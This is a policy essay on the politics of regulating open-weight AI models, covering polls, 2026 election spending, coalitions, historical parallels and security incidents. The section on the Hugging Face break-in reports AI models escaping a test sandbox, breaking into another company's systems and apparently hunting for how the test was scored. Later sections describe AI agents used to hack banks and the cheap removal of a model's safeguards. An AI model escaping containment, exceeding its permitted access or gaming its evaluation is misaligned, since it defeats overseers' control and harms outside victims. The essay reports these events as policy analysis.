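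The results took years. In Virginia, Democrats won the legislature in 2019 with Everytown's help, and the next year the state required background checks on all gun sales and passed a red-flag law. But about 22,000 gun-rights supporters rallied in Richmond in January 2020, and four Democratic senators later helped to shelve a ban on assault weapons. Even with its own party in power, a well-organised movement could pass rules on future sales more easily than a ban on weapons that people treasured.

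Supporters of AI rules have petitions and money but nothing as developed as Everytown's network of local volunteers. They might build one faster than Everytown did, since bereaved parents, union members and Bannon's listeners already belong to groups that can reach them. But most of those groups exist for other purposes, and they would have to ask their members to vote on AI.

Legislators with different aims can trade provisions to pass a bill. Since 1973 Congress has usually put farm subsidies and food stamps in the same bill. Urban legislators vote for subsidies they dislike, and legislators from farming districts vote for food aid, because neither side could easily pass its own programme alone. When the House separated the two in 2013, the farm bill passed by only eight votes, and Congress recombined them the following year.

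An AI bill could likewise combine testing of frontier models with child-safety rules and limits on copying performers. Blackburn's deal with Cruz was such a trade. According to Transformer, she had hoped it would also help her bill on children's online safety. The deal collapsed within a day because lawyers outside Congress could show her allies that she was getting less than she thought. A trade has to satisfy both the legislators and the groups behind them, and each added partner could also withdraw.

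### Which coalitions could pass which rules

Parents, creators, state officials and populists seem able to keep blocking a broad federal override of state law. They can also pass state rules on chatbots and deepfakes, which have support in both parties. Most such rules apply to companies that offer a service, so they often wouldn't cover an open-weight developer, even without an exemption.

Safety groups, AI employees and closed-model companies are better placed to win rules that require disclosure, incident reports and outside audits from the largest developers. They have few voters but considerable expertise, and the companies already do much of what these rules require. They could probably also get funding for research on the pacing tools that the employees requested, since the research wouldn't require anyone to slow down.

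Limits on Chinese models or on distillation would depend on security hawks, with help from closed-model companies. A president can impose many of these limits under existing trade and export laws, so the hawks need to persuade a few officials rather than 60 senators. Nvidia and the start-ups have shown that they can persuade the same officials not to impose limits.

A government veto over open releases would need support from most of these groups at once, and nearly all of them could settle for something else. Parents might accept safer chatbots, hawks a ban on Chinese models, and populists an easier way to sue technology companies. Only the safety groups would think a bill without power over open releases had missed its main purpose, and they are among the smallest partners.

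## How many people would vote or organise over open models

The people who would fight for open-weight models may also be few. Nobody has counted the Americans who run such models, and no public poll has measured how many voters would choose a candidate because of the candidate's position on them. The available evidence is partial counts, polls about AI in general, and the 2026 elections, the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily.

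### Partial counts

The largest figures count downloads rather than people. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). But that total is worldwide, and a company's software may download the same model every time it starts a new server. a16z also cites a study it carried out with OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, in which Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of usage in some weeks of 2025. Many people who use a model this way never download it, and someone using an app that runs on Qwen may not know that it does.

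Lee and colleagues counted 61,408 different users who commented on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. The count excludes people who only read the forum or who run models without using Reddit, but it includes people outside the United States and people who commented only once.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults in early April, gives a much looser upper limit. It found that 11% had used AI to help with coding, which would be about 30 million people. Most of them probably use closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude. The 11% is also less precise than it would be if all 1,082 people had answered questions about every task, because each person answered about only some of them.

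Recognising a model's name is even weaker evidence that someone uses it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 67% of 1,690 adults had heard of "Meta AI / Llama". But Meta AI is an assistant inside Facebook and WhatsApp, so many of these people may never have heard of Llama. Only 31% had heard of DeepSeek.

| Group | Number in the United States | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gun owners | Roughly 90 million adults | Survey answers |
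| NRA members | About 5 million, by the NRA's past claims | People who paid dues |
| Home-schooled children | Roughly 1.8 million, in perhaps a million families | School and survey estimates |
| HSLDA members | A little over 90,000 families | Families who paid dues |
| People who have used AI for coding | Roughly 30 million adults | Survey answers, mostly from users of closed models |
| Commenters on r/LocalLLaMA | 61,408 worldwide | People who posted at least once in about two years |

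The highest estimate of open-model users is therefore about 500 times the lowest. The highest is a third of the number of gun owners, and the lowest is smaller than HSLDA's membership. NRA and HSLDA members have paid to join, unlike forum commenters, so a group of commenters would probably produce fewer activists than the same number of members.

### What the polls asked

Recent polls find that large majorities support AI safety rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which draws on the same June survey, reports that 89% of adults wanted companies to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a risky system. Respondents could easily support giving the government that authority without knowing that it would affect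 open releases most.

The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced systems. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred even the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. The poll measured which policies people prefer, but not whether they will think about the issue again.

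Respondents who hear the case against regulating AI still tend to support regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025 (questionnaire for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Many were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities of both parties favoured all five domestic proposals they considered (University of Maryland, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

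AI is less prominent when pollsters compare it with other issues. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, polled more than 6,000 people and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

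By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Few people thought either party was better at handling AI. This makes it harder to vote on the issue, because voters need to know which candidate to vote against.

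Pollsters have rarely asked about open models. In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about "open-source" AI, which TIME described as the view that companies should be allowed to release the source code of their powerful AI systems. Voters seemed broadly sceptical. But the poll is more than two years old, and most respondents probably had no settled opinion on source code, the same problem Converse identified with answers about housing and electric power. The poll is therefore weak evidence of a majority that politicians need to fear.

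Open-weight advocates have a popular argument about concentrated power. In a YouGov survey of about 1,200 adults, commissioned by the start-up group Little Tech Association, 71% said technology companies had too much power and 2% said they had too little (Axios, *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, 2026). However, people who distrust large technology companies may want to regulate them more, and many of the largest signed the open-weights letter.

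People who know AI well do not necessarily oppose regulating it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that frequent users, self-described experts and people working in technology generally supported regulation, though they were more willing than others to involve the companies. An estimate of the opposition to frontier rules should therefore not include every programmer, or even every user of open models.

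### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Two networks of super PACs brought AI money into the 2026 elections. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February, according to WYSU (2026).

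Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, on 23 June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First and other groups that favour safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, Rogelberg reports. Before the vote, each network had a poll suggesting that its advertisements were working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

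Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Many people had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. Voters could therefore reject Bores without rejecting regulation, so the result is poor evidence that supporting AI rules loses a candidate votes.

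The race is more useful as a test of whether open-model users would organise. Bores was an obvious choice if they wanted to make an example of a legislator, because he had co-written the RAISE Act's original ban on risky releases and was running in a city with many programmers. There is no sign that they organised against him, perhaps partly because the ban was no longer in the act.

AI workers who favour safety rules have been more active. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. On Hill's theory, a donation is better evidence than a signature of how strongly someone feels. Many of these donors are well paid and work for companies with an interest in the rules, but people who run models at home have done nothing similar.

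Supporting regulation did not prevent a candidate in Utah from winning either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after attacking AI super PACs, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### The November results

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The competitive November race they spent the most on was in South Carolina, where they supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, although *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the figure as $4.1 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her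 "Data Center Darline".

Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races also lost. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These losses do not prove that voters punished the candidates for their AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, and economic issues did the most damage to Republicans, according to CBS News (2026). Republicans faced much the same problem whether or not they had AI money. Public First's side also won in Colorado's 8th district, where Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated the Republican it had spent $600,000 opposing, but a Democrat might have won there anyway.

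The exit polls provide better evidence that one part of the AI debate mattered to voters. More than half said data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hardly anyone had voted on the issue in 2024. These voters may not care about model weights, but the change shows that a small group is taking a risk if it relies on the majority staying indifferent to an AI issue.

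Open weights do not seem to have been an issue in any race. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that most of the advertisements in a library of more than 175 paid for by AI groups did not mention AI. In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised that their candidates would resist President Trump, according to Fortune (2026). The NRA, by contrast, tells its members exactly how a legislator voted on guns. The AI groups presumably avoid mentioning AI because they doubt it will win votes.

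Leading the Future would also be an awkward defender of open weights. Andreessen Horowitz signed the open-weights letter early, while Brockman's company makes its money from closed models. Its donors want to prevent strict state laws, but they might disagree about a rule that restricted only open releases.

### Fairshake's money and its voters

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, is the usual model for this kind of campaign. It spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar, with votes from 18 Senate Democrats.

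Money can substitute for single-issue voters. Cryptocurrency owners could plausibly have been such voters. The Federal Reserve found that about 7% of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in 2023, and a campaign group called Stand With Crypto tried to organise them. But advertisements from Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. They attacked or praised candidates on subjects that other voters cared about. A senator could fear $40 million of hostile advertising even if she doubted that cryptocurrency owners would vote against her.

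Fairshake's reputation for deciding elections was partly undeserved. It claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its 2024 races, but White found that 82% of the candidates whom Stand With Crypto endorsed that year already had at least a 75% chance of winning. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so he might have lost even if Fairshake had not spent money against him.

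Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to supporting losing candidates. Legislators now have less reason to fear Fairshake, though a national swing to the Democrats helped Brown in 2026, after the swing to Trump had hurt him in his previous race.

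Companies that depend on open weights could still copy Fairshake's method, even without home users' support. Nvidia alone could easily match its budget. But the threat of election spending works only while politicians believe it, and in 2026 expensive campaigns by the technology industry lost publicly. Gun owners' reputation also suffered when candidates defied them and won, but gun owners kept voting on guns after the advertisements stopped.

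### An illustration of the numbers

The vote condition explained earlier shows what each guess about users would imply. Suppose 120 million people vote in a midterm election, and 70% of them support a bill that would let the government block the release of dangerous models. That is ten points lower than in Verasight's survey, to allow for the fact that polls often overstate support for a particular law.

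The low case counts every forum commenter as an American voter. In the middle case, about one in ten people who use AI for coding runs open models, which would make open-model users 1% of the electorate. In the high case, nearly all of those coders run them. All three cases assume that every user opposes the bill, which probably overstates the opposition. The shares of users who would base their vote on the bill are guesses.

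**Illustration only: these are assumptions, not survey findings.**

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-model users who vote | 60,000 (0.05%) | 1.2 million (1%) | 12 million (10%) |
| Share who would vote on this issue | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Single-issue voters nationally | 3,000 | 120,000 | 2.4 million |
| Single-issue voters per House district | 7 | About 280 | About 5,500 |
| Supporters of the bill who would cancel them out by voting on it | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 35 |

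In the low case, open-model users have no electoral weight. In the middle case, they would outweigh the bill's supporters only if fewer than one supporter in 700 voted on the issue. That is possible because hardly anyone votes on AI safety yet, but the advantage would be fragile. The 60,000 people who had signed the petition against the state moratorium by mid-June 2025 would cancel half of that advantage if they cared as much about this bill. Open-model users would begin to resemble gun owners only in the high case, since gun owners would supply about 4 million single-issue voters even at the middle rate of 10%.

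To matter nationally, a group probably needs a net advantage of about one point of the vote over its opponents. If no supporter of the bill based their vote on it, open-model users could reach one point if they were 5% of the electorate and 20% of them based their vote on the bill, or if they were 10% of the electorate and 10% of them did. If one supporter in a hundred also based their vote on the bill, they would cancel 0.7 points of the users' advantage. Users would then need to be 8.5% of the electorate even if 20% of them based their vote on the bill, which is close to the high case.

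A smaller group could decide a single close race. A voter who switches between the two leading candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the 280 voters in the middle case could change it by up to 560. Only one or two House races are that close in a typical election. In 2024, for example, Adam Gray won California's 13th district by 187 votes.

Users are probably more concentrated around San Francisco, Seattle or Austin. If they were five times as common in one district there as in the country as a whole, that district would have about 1,400 single-issue voters in the middle case. Many such districts are safe for one party, but those 1,400 would be almost 2% of the voters in a primary with a turnout of 80,000, if they all voted. Open-model users are therefore most likely to frighten a politician in a primary in a technology district.

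Open-model users would need far fewer people to get legislators' attention by telephone than by voting. If the middle case's 120,000 committed users each called one senator, every senator would receive 1,200 calls on average, compared with about 90 contacts per senator in the campaign that helped to defeat the moratorium. Even a tenth of those users could make more calls than that campaign did. Open-model users may well be too few to threaten most legislators at the polls but numerous enough, if somebody can reach them, to win a correction to a badly drafted bill, as home-schoolers did in 1994.

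### Surveys and experiments that would help

A survey could narrow the range of estimates for how many people use open models, but it would need a very large sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and grouped them by how much they use AI. If 1% of adults run open models, that sample would have included only about 13 of them, and finding 400 would require screening about 40,000 people. The survey should ask whether people have run a downloaded model on their own computer in the past month, and it could list an invented model to identify people who overstate their use. It should also ask whether they vote, in which district and for which party.

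An experiment could show users pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on party, taxes, abortion and open weights, then measure how often the position on open weights changes their choice. This would be a better test than only asking users whether the issue is important to them. The most important group is users who would abandon their own party's candidate. The experiment should also include people who support safety rules, because the vote condition depends on how often the issue changes each group's choice. An open-ended question about the country's most important problem, like the one Gallup (2026) asks, would help show whether either side thinks of AI unprompted.

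Evidence of what people do would be more convincing than their answers about hypothetical choices. The makers of LM Studio or Ollama could show a random half of their American users a notice about a real bill, with a link for contacting Congress, and compare what the two halves did. Researchers could then use public voter records to see whether the people who responded voted in the next primary. These records do not show whom anyone voted for, so researchers would still need a survey after the election.

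The most persuasive evidence would come from a legislator in a competitive seat who voted to restrict open releases and then ran for re-election. Researchers could compare her share of open-model users' votes with that of similar legislators who voted against the restrictions. If fewer than one user in twenty changed their vote, even 12 million users would shift the national vote by only half a point. Politicians would have good reason to treat these users as they treat gun owners if there were millions of them and one in five changed their vote.

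## Whether a security scare would break the resistance

Open-model users could outweigh a much larger majority only while few people in that majority base their votes on AI policy. A disaster could change that within days. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that makes the wider public care about an issue. After such events, legislators have passed laws they had avoided for years. But public attention fades, sometimes before Congress votes.

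### What a disaster does to the arithmetic

In the earlier example, a bill's supporters lost to a minority because only 3% of them voted on the issue. They would outvote the minority if that rate rose above about 8.6%. Suppose a disaster raised it to 12%, and half of the increase wore off every two months. The supporters would then outvote the minority for about six weeks. If the rate jumped to 20%, they would do so for a little over three months. These rates are invented, but the Senate took four months to vote on background checks after Sandy Hook and only one month to pass a gun law after Uvalde.

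According to Mowl, the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that the more people hear about a problem, the more harshly they judge current policy, so disasters help groups that want change. Open-weight advocates mostly want the law to stay as it is.

Not every disaster breaks resistance to new laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less effect on policy because its damage was hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Birkland's book *After Disaster*. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital and killed patients would do visible harm, as the oil spill did, while a theft of bank data is more like Three Mile Island.

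Even a frightened public may not get a new law. Galanis et al. (2026) call this an "attention–policy translation failure" in their work on climate change. A flood can convince voters that climate change is dangerous, but also leave the government with less money and more urgent problems than emissions. After a cyberattack, a government might similarly concentrate on repairing networks rather than regulating AI developers.

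### Model aircraft and drones

Model-aircraft hobbyists are the closest parallel to people who run AI models at home. They won a legal exemption as a minority that cared intensely about the issue, but lost most of it six years later.

In 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing rules for small unmanned aircraft, and hobbyists feared the rules would cover them. The Academy of Model Aeronautics had 143,000 members in 2,400 clubs, who sent Congress 90,000 letters that year, according to its *Senate joins House in passing FAA bill, exemption for aeromodeling* (2012). In *President's Perspective*, the academy's president, Brown (2012), recalled congressional staff telling him they had not realised how passionate the members were. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, sponsored an amendment for them that became Section 336 of the 2012 aviation act. It prohibited the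 FAA from making any rule about model aircraft flown for recreation under a national club's safety guidelines. The agency could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

Then cheap camera drones brought new owners into the hobby. Many assumed that the exemption covered them but did not follow the Academy's procedures, as the law firm Wiley explained in *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*. By January 2018 about 878,000 hobbyists had registered with the FAA, six times the Academy's membership in 2012.

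People feared that a drone would hit an airliner, and some also feared terrorist attacks. In September 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, causing minor damage and no injuries, according to the NTSB's *Inflight collision of UAS and helicopter*. A few months later, a video filmed from a drone showed an airliner passing just beneath the drone as the plane came in to land. The largest airline pilots' union, the air traffic controllers' association and the main airline lobby then wrote to Congress asking it to change Section 336. They argued that the FAA might never find the operator because it could not require hobbyists' drones to carry electronic identification (ALPA, NATCA and A4A, 2018).

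Companies also turned against the exemption. In April 2018 the Commercial Drone Alliance asked Congress to repeal it, citing irresponsible flying by unregulated hobbyists (Reagan 2018, *Commercial Drone Alliance Wants Congress to Repeal Sec. 336*). DroneDJ reported that Amazon, which planned to deliver parcels by drone, wanted hobbyists to follow the same FAA rules as everyone else. The House passed a compromise, but Peter DeFazio, a senior Democrat on its transport committee, pressed for full repeal. Leaders of both chambers then settled the text in what the Academy of Model Aeronautics described as closed-door negotiations. Just before the Senate voted, the Academy urged its members to object, but the bill passed and President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018.

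Under the new law, hobbyists could still fly without a pilot's certificate, but they faced a 400-foot ceiling and a knowledge test, and the FAA could require electronic identification. The Academy thought the ceiling would prevent about 30% of its operations, according to Saginario (2018), in *Hobbyist View*. But the Academy also hoped to gain official recognition, and a volunteer for a new group of drone racers said its members saw no "show-stopping" problems.

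The hobbyists lost because pilots, airlines and drone companies had begun to care about the exemption, whereas hardly anybody had organised against it in 2012. The public had not turned against them, since nobody had died and most voters had probably never heard of Section 336. An exemption for people who run AI models at home could fail in the same way. It might look harmless while home models are weak, but less so once they can find flaws in bank software. AI hobbyists would be especially likely to lose it if companies such as Microsoft decided that tighter rules for amateurs would make customers trust the companies' products more.

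### Encryption

Defenders of strong encryption did better against more powerful opponents. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let the government unscramble them. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The FBI and the National Security Agency warned that criminals and terrorists could otherwise talk without anyone listening.

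Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and technology companies opposed the plan, and more than 40,000 people signed an online petition against it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow. Few customers wanted a telephone that the government could unlock, and the administration gave up on the chip. Its later escrow plans also failed. Companies meanwhile complained that limits on exporting strong encryption were sending foreign customers to competitors, and by January 2000 the administration had removed most of those limits.

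The defenders of encryption may not have been a minority. In a 1994 TIME/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip, a government plan to listen to people's calls, after hearing a description of it. Such a plan is easier to dislike than a safety test for AI companies.

Even major terrorist attacks did not change the outcome. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, while the dispute was going on, and key escrow still failed. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within about a month. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed that October, expanded surveillance in many other ways but did not bring back key escrow.

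By then banks and online shops relied on encryption, and weakening it would have made them easier to rob. Apple made a similar argument when the FBI wanted its help unlocking the iPhone of one of the two attackers who murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A Pew poll found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should help and 38% thought it should not. Two senators drafted a bill to make companies decode data under a court order, but it never passed, and the FBI got into the phone with outside help.

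If hospitals, banks and security teams come to depend on open-weight models, restricting them after an attack could be similarly unattractive. These institutions now depend on open-weight models much less than shops depended on encryption in 2001. The comparison is also imperfect because a capable model can help someone commit a crime, while encryption can only hide one.

### Files for printed guns

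The dispute over printed guns is closer to the one over open weights in another respect, because it concerned files that anyone could copy. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, published instructions for printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told him to take them down. Officials and gun-control groups feared that criminals could make guns without serial numbers that might get past metal detectors.

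Wilson's company sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, arguing that publishing the files was free speech. The Trump administration agreed in a 2018 settlement to let him publish, but several states sued and a judge blocked the release hours before it was due. The NRA did not back him, and pointed out that undetectable guns were already illegal. Since then, federal rules have required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, and New Jersey has made it a crime to give them to unlicensed people.

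Congress did much less. In December 2013 it renewed the ban on undetectable guns for ten years but did not require guns to have permanent metal parts, a rule that would have addressed Wilson's pistol. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, a large health insurer, in Manhattan, and police said the man they arrested had a partly 3D-printed pistol. Congress passed no restriction on files for printing guns in the following year.

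The killing had little effect on federal law, even though it received enormous attention and involved a printed weapon. Many people talked about health insurance rather than the weapon. Gun owners also had allies in Congress, and a new restriction could not have removed the copies already in circulation. A ban on open weights could not remove existing copies either, though it could still slow the spread of later, more capable models.

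### Kimi K3 and the charge of theft

Officials and lawmakers in Washington were suspicious of Chinese models before they had heard of Kimi K3. In April 2026 the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The following week two House committees began investigating American companies that used Chinese models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding program Cursor.

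Moonshot's announcement of K3 on 16 July made the dispute urgent. Shares in American AI companies fell, and independent testers placed the model near Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, according to ComplexDiscovery. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If K3 was a copy, American companies could attribute its low price to theft, and officials could punish Moonshot without showing that its model was dangerous.

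The evidence for large-scale copying of Fable is disputed. Moonshot had denied distillation the day before and credited its own design. Some researchers doubted that Fable 5 had been available long enough before K3 was finished, and Masnick points out that the government had forced the model offline for part of that time. Moonshot might still have used some of Fable's outputs late in training, or copied an earlier model. The timing therefore casts more doubt on the scale of the alleged copying than on whether any took place.

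Officials talked about sanctions and bans, and companies responded with the open letters of July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the administration had not put any accused developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy. It reported that new safeguards meant others could extract 90 to 99% less reasoning text, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to intervene.

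K3 also gave American open-weight developers an argument for public support. If companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good, a ban leaves those companies with nothing equivalent. The two committees accepted this in a report published on 20 November, which put its first group of recommendations under the heading "Build the American Alternative" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The scare over a Chinese open-weight model led some of China's harshest critics in Congress to ask for more open weights.

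### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. For the test, the company had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluation group, concluded in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

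Two days after the disclosure, Baeza Garcia reported on the House "kill switch" bill. Its supporters' case was that if models can break out of a leading company's own test, the government needs a way to stop them, which it would not have for downloaded copies.

Defenders of open weights drew the opposite lesson. Their July letter warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Greenberg wrote in *Tech CEOs Defend Open-Weight AI Models to Lawmakers* that the break-in was perhaps the best example of this. The attackers were closed models, and the victim had turned to a Chinese open-weight model after American closed ones refused to help.

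This embarrassed the closed companies, but they could fix much of the problem by giving trusted security teams access to models that refuse fewer requests. Hugging Face's experience supports letting defenders keep a capable model on their own machines more than it supports letting everyone download one. Still, a hospital under attack at night may not have time to apply for special access.

The break-in did little to directly support a rule against open release. Rules on how companies contain their models during testing would have addressed it, and an open-weight developer could follow those rules and then publish its weights. The legal consequences so far have fallen on a closed company. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

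The break-in could still hurt open weights later. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so a model with similar abilities might soon be available to download. According to the House committees' report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's (Z.ai's) newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report added that anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

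### Chinese weights and open weights

Politicians often discuss restricting Chinese weights and restricting open weights together, but the former depends on who made a model and the latter on how its maker released it. Somebody who worries about Chinese influence can support American open-weight models, as the House committees do. Concern about terrorists requires treating equally capable Chinese and American models alike, as Amodei does in asking for tests of both.

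Most of the recent proposals concern China. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon ban models from ten Chinese companies. Zhou reports that neither measure had become law by mid-October. The House committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

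None of these proposals would stop a hobbyist from running Kimi at home, but a start-up that built its product on Kimi could lose the government as a customer. The Senate's section also covers "derivative models", which it defines to include models fine-tuned, compressed, merged or distilled from a banned one. An American company could therefore be unable to sell its own open-weight model to the Pentagon if it had trained the model largely on the outputs of Alibaba's Qwen.

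The committees want to act early because of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought their products because they were cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The report argues that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products. That is a good reason to require suppliers to disclose which models they use, but less clearly a reason for a ban, since a company that runs a model on its own machines does not depend on the maker to keep it working.

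A broad ban on Chinese weights would hurt open-model users even if Congress left American weights alone. By Raschka's measure, switching from the best Chinese open-weight model to the best American one on 3 December would have set them back by nearly three months. Masnick also argues that under a ban, developers elsewhere could build on Chinese models while Americans could not. If American open-weight models caught up, a ban would do less harm and start-ups would have less reason to oppose it.

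### A disaster traced to an open model

The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 did not end the argument over regulation. They are an early test of whether serious harm caused by an open-weight model would end it, as supporters of regulation might expect.

The attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that searches networks for weaknesses, and ran it mainly with a DeepSeek open-weight model. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings.

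But the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Supporters of restrictions could blame DeepSeek's weights, and opponents could reply that the attacker used American companies' products too. To show that the open weights mattered, investigators would have to establish that the attacker would have failed without them, perhaps because a company running a closed model would have noticed the misuse and shut down the account.

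CrowdStrike could identify the models only because the attacker had carelessly left folders open on his servers, exposing his configuration files and session records. A more careful criminal who ran a downloaded model on his own computer would leave no records with any AI company. A disaster caused by an open-weight model may therefore be harder to trace to the model than one caused by a closed model.

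The Korean authorities mostly blamed the banks' defences and their own. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of five large banks to explain their security. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission said there was "no choice but to use AI" against such attacks, and the government considered loosening rules that keep banks' networks separate from outside services. The first response was to give banks more access to AI, not to restrict open weights. In Washington, the House committees called the attacks an early warning, but did so in a report about Chinese models.

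These attacks were fairly small, and deaths would provoke a stronger response. Even then, the result would depend on who made the model and whether a proposed rule could plausibly have prevented the harm. The table shows whether various events would likely strengthen or weaken the case for regulation, judging by the cases above.

| Event | Effect on Chinese weights | Effect on open weights as such |
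|---|---|---|
| Deaths traced to a modified Chinese model | Much stronger case for a ban | Stronger case for testing before release |
| Deaths traced to a modified American open-weight model | Little change | Strongest case for restriction |
| Proof that a Chinese developer planted a hidden flaw | Much stronger case for a ban | Favours American open models |
| Proof of large-scale distillation | Stronger case for sanctions | Little change |
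| Another escape by a closed company's models | Little change | Favours openness, unless Congress responds by licensing every developer |
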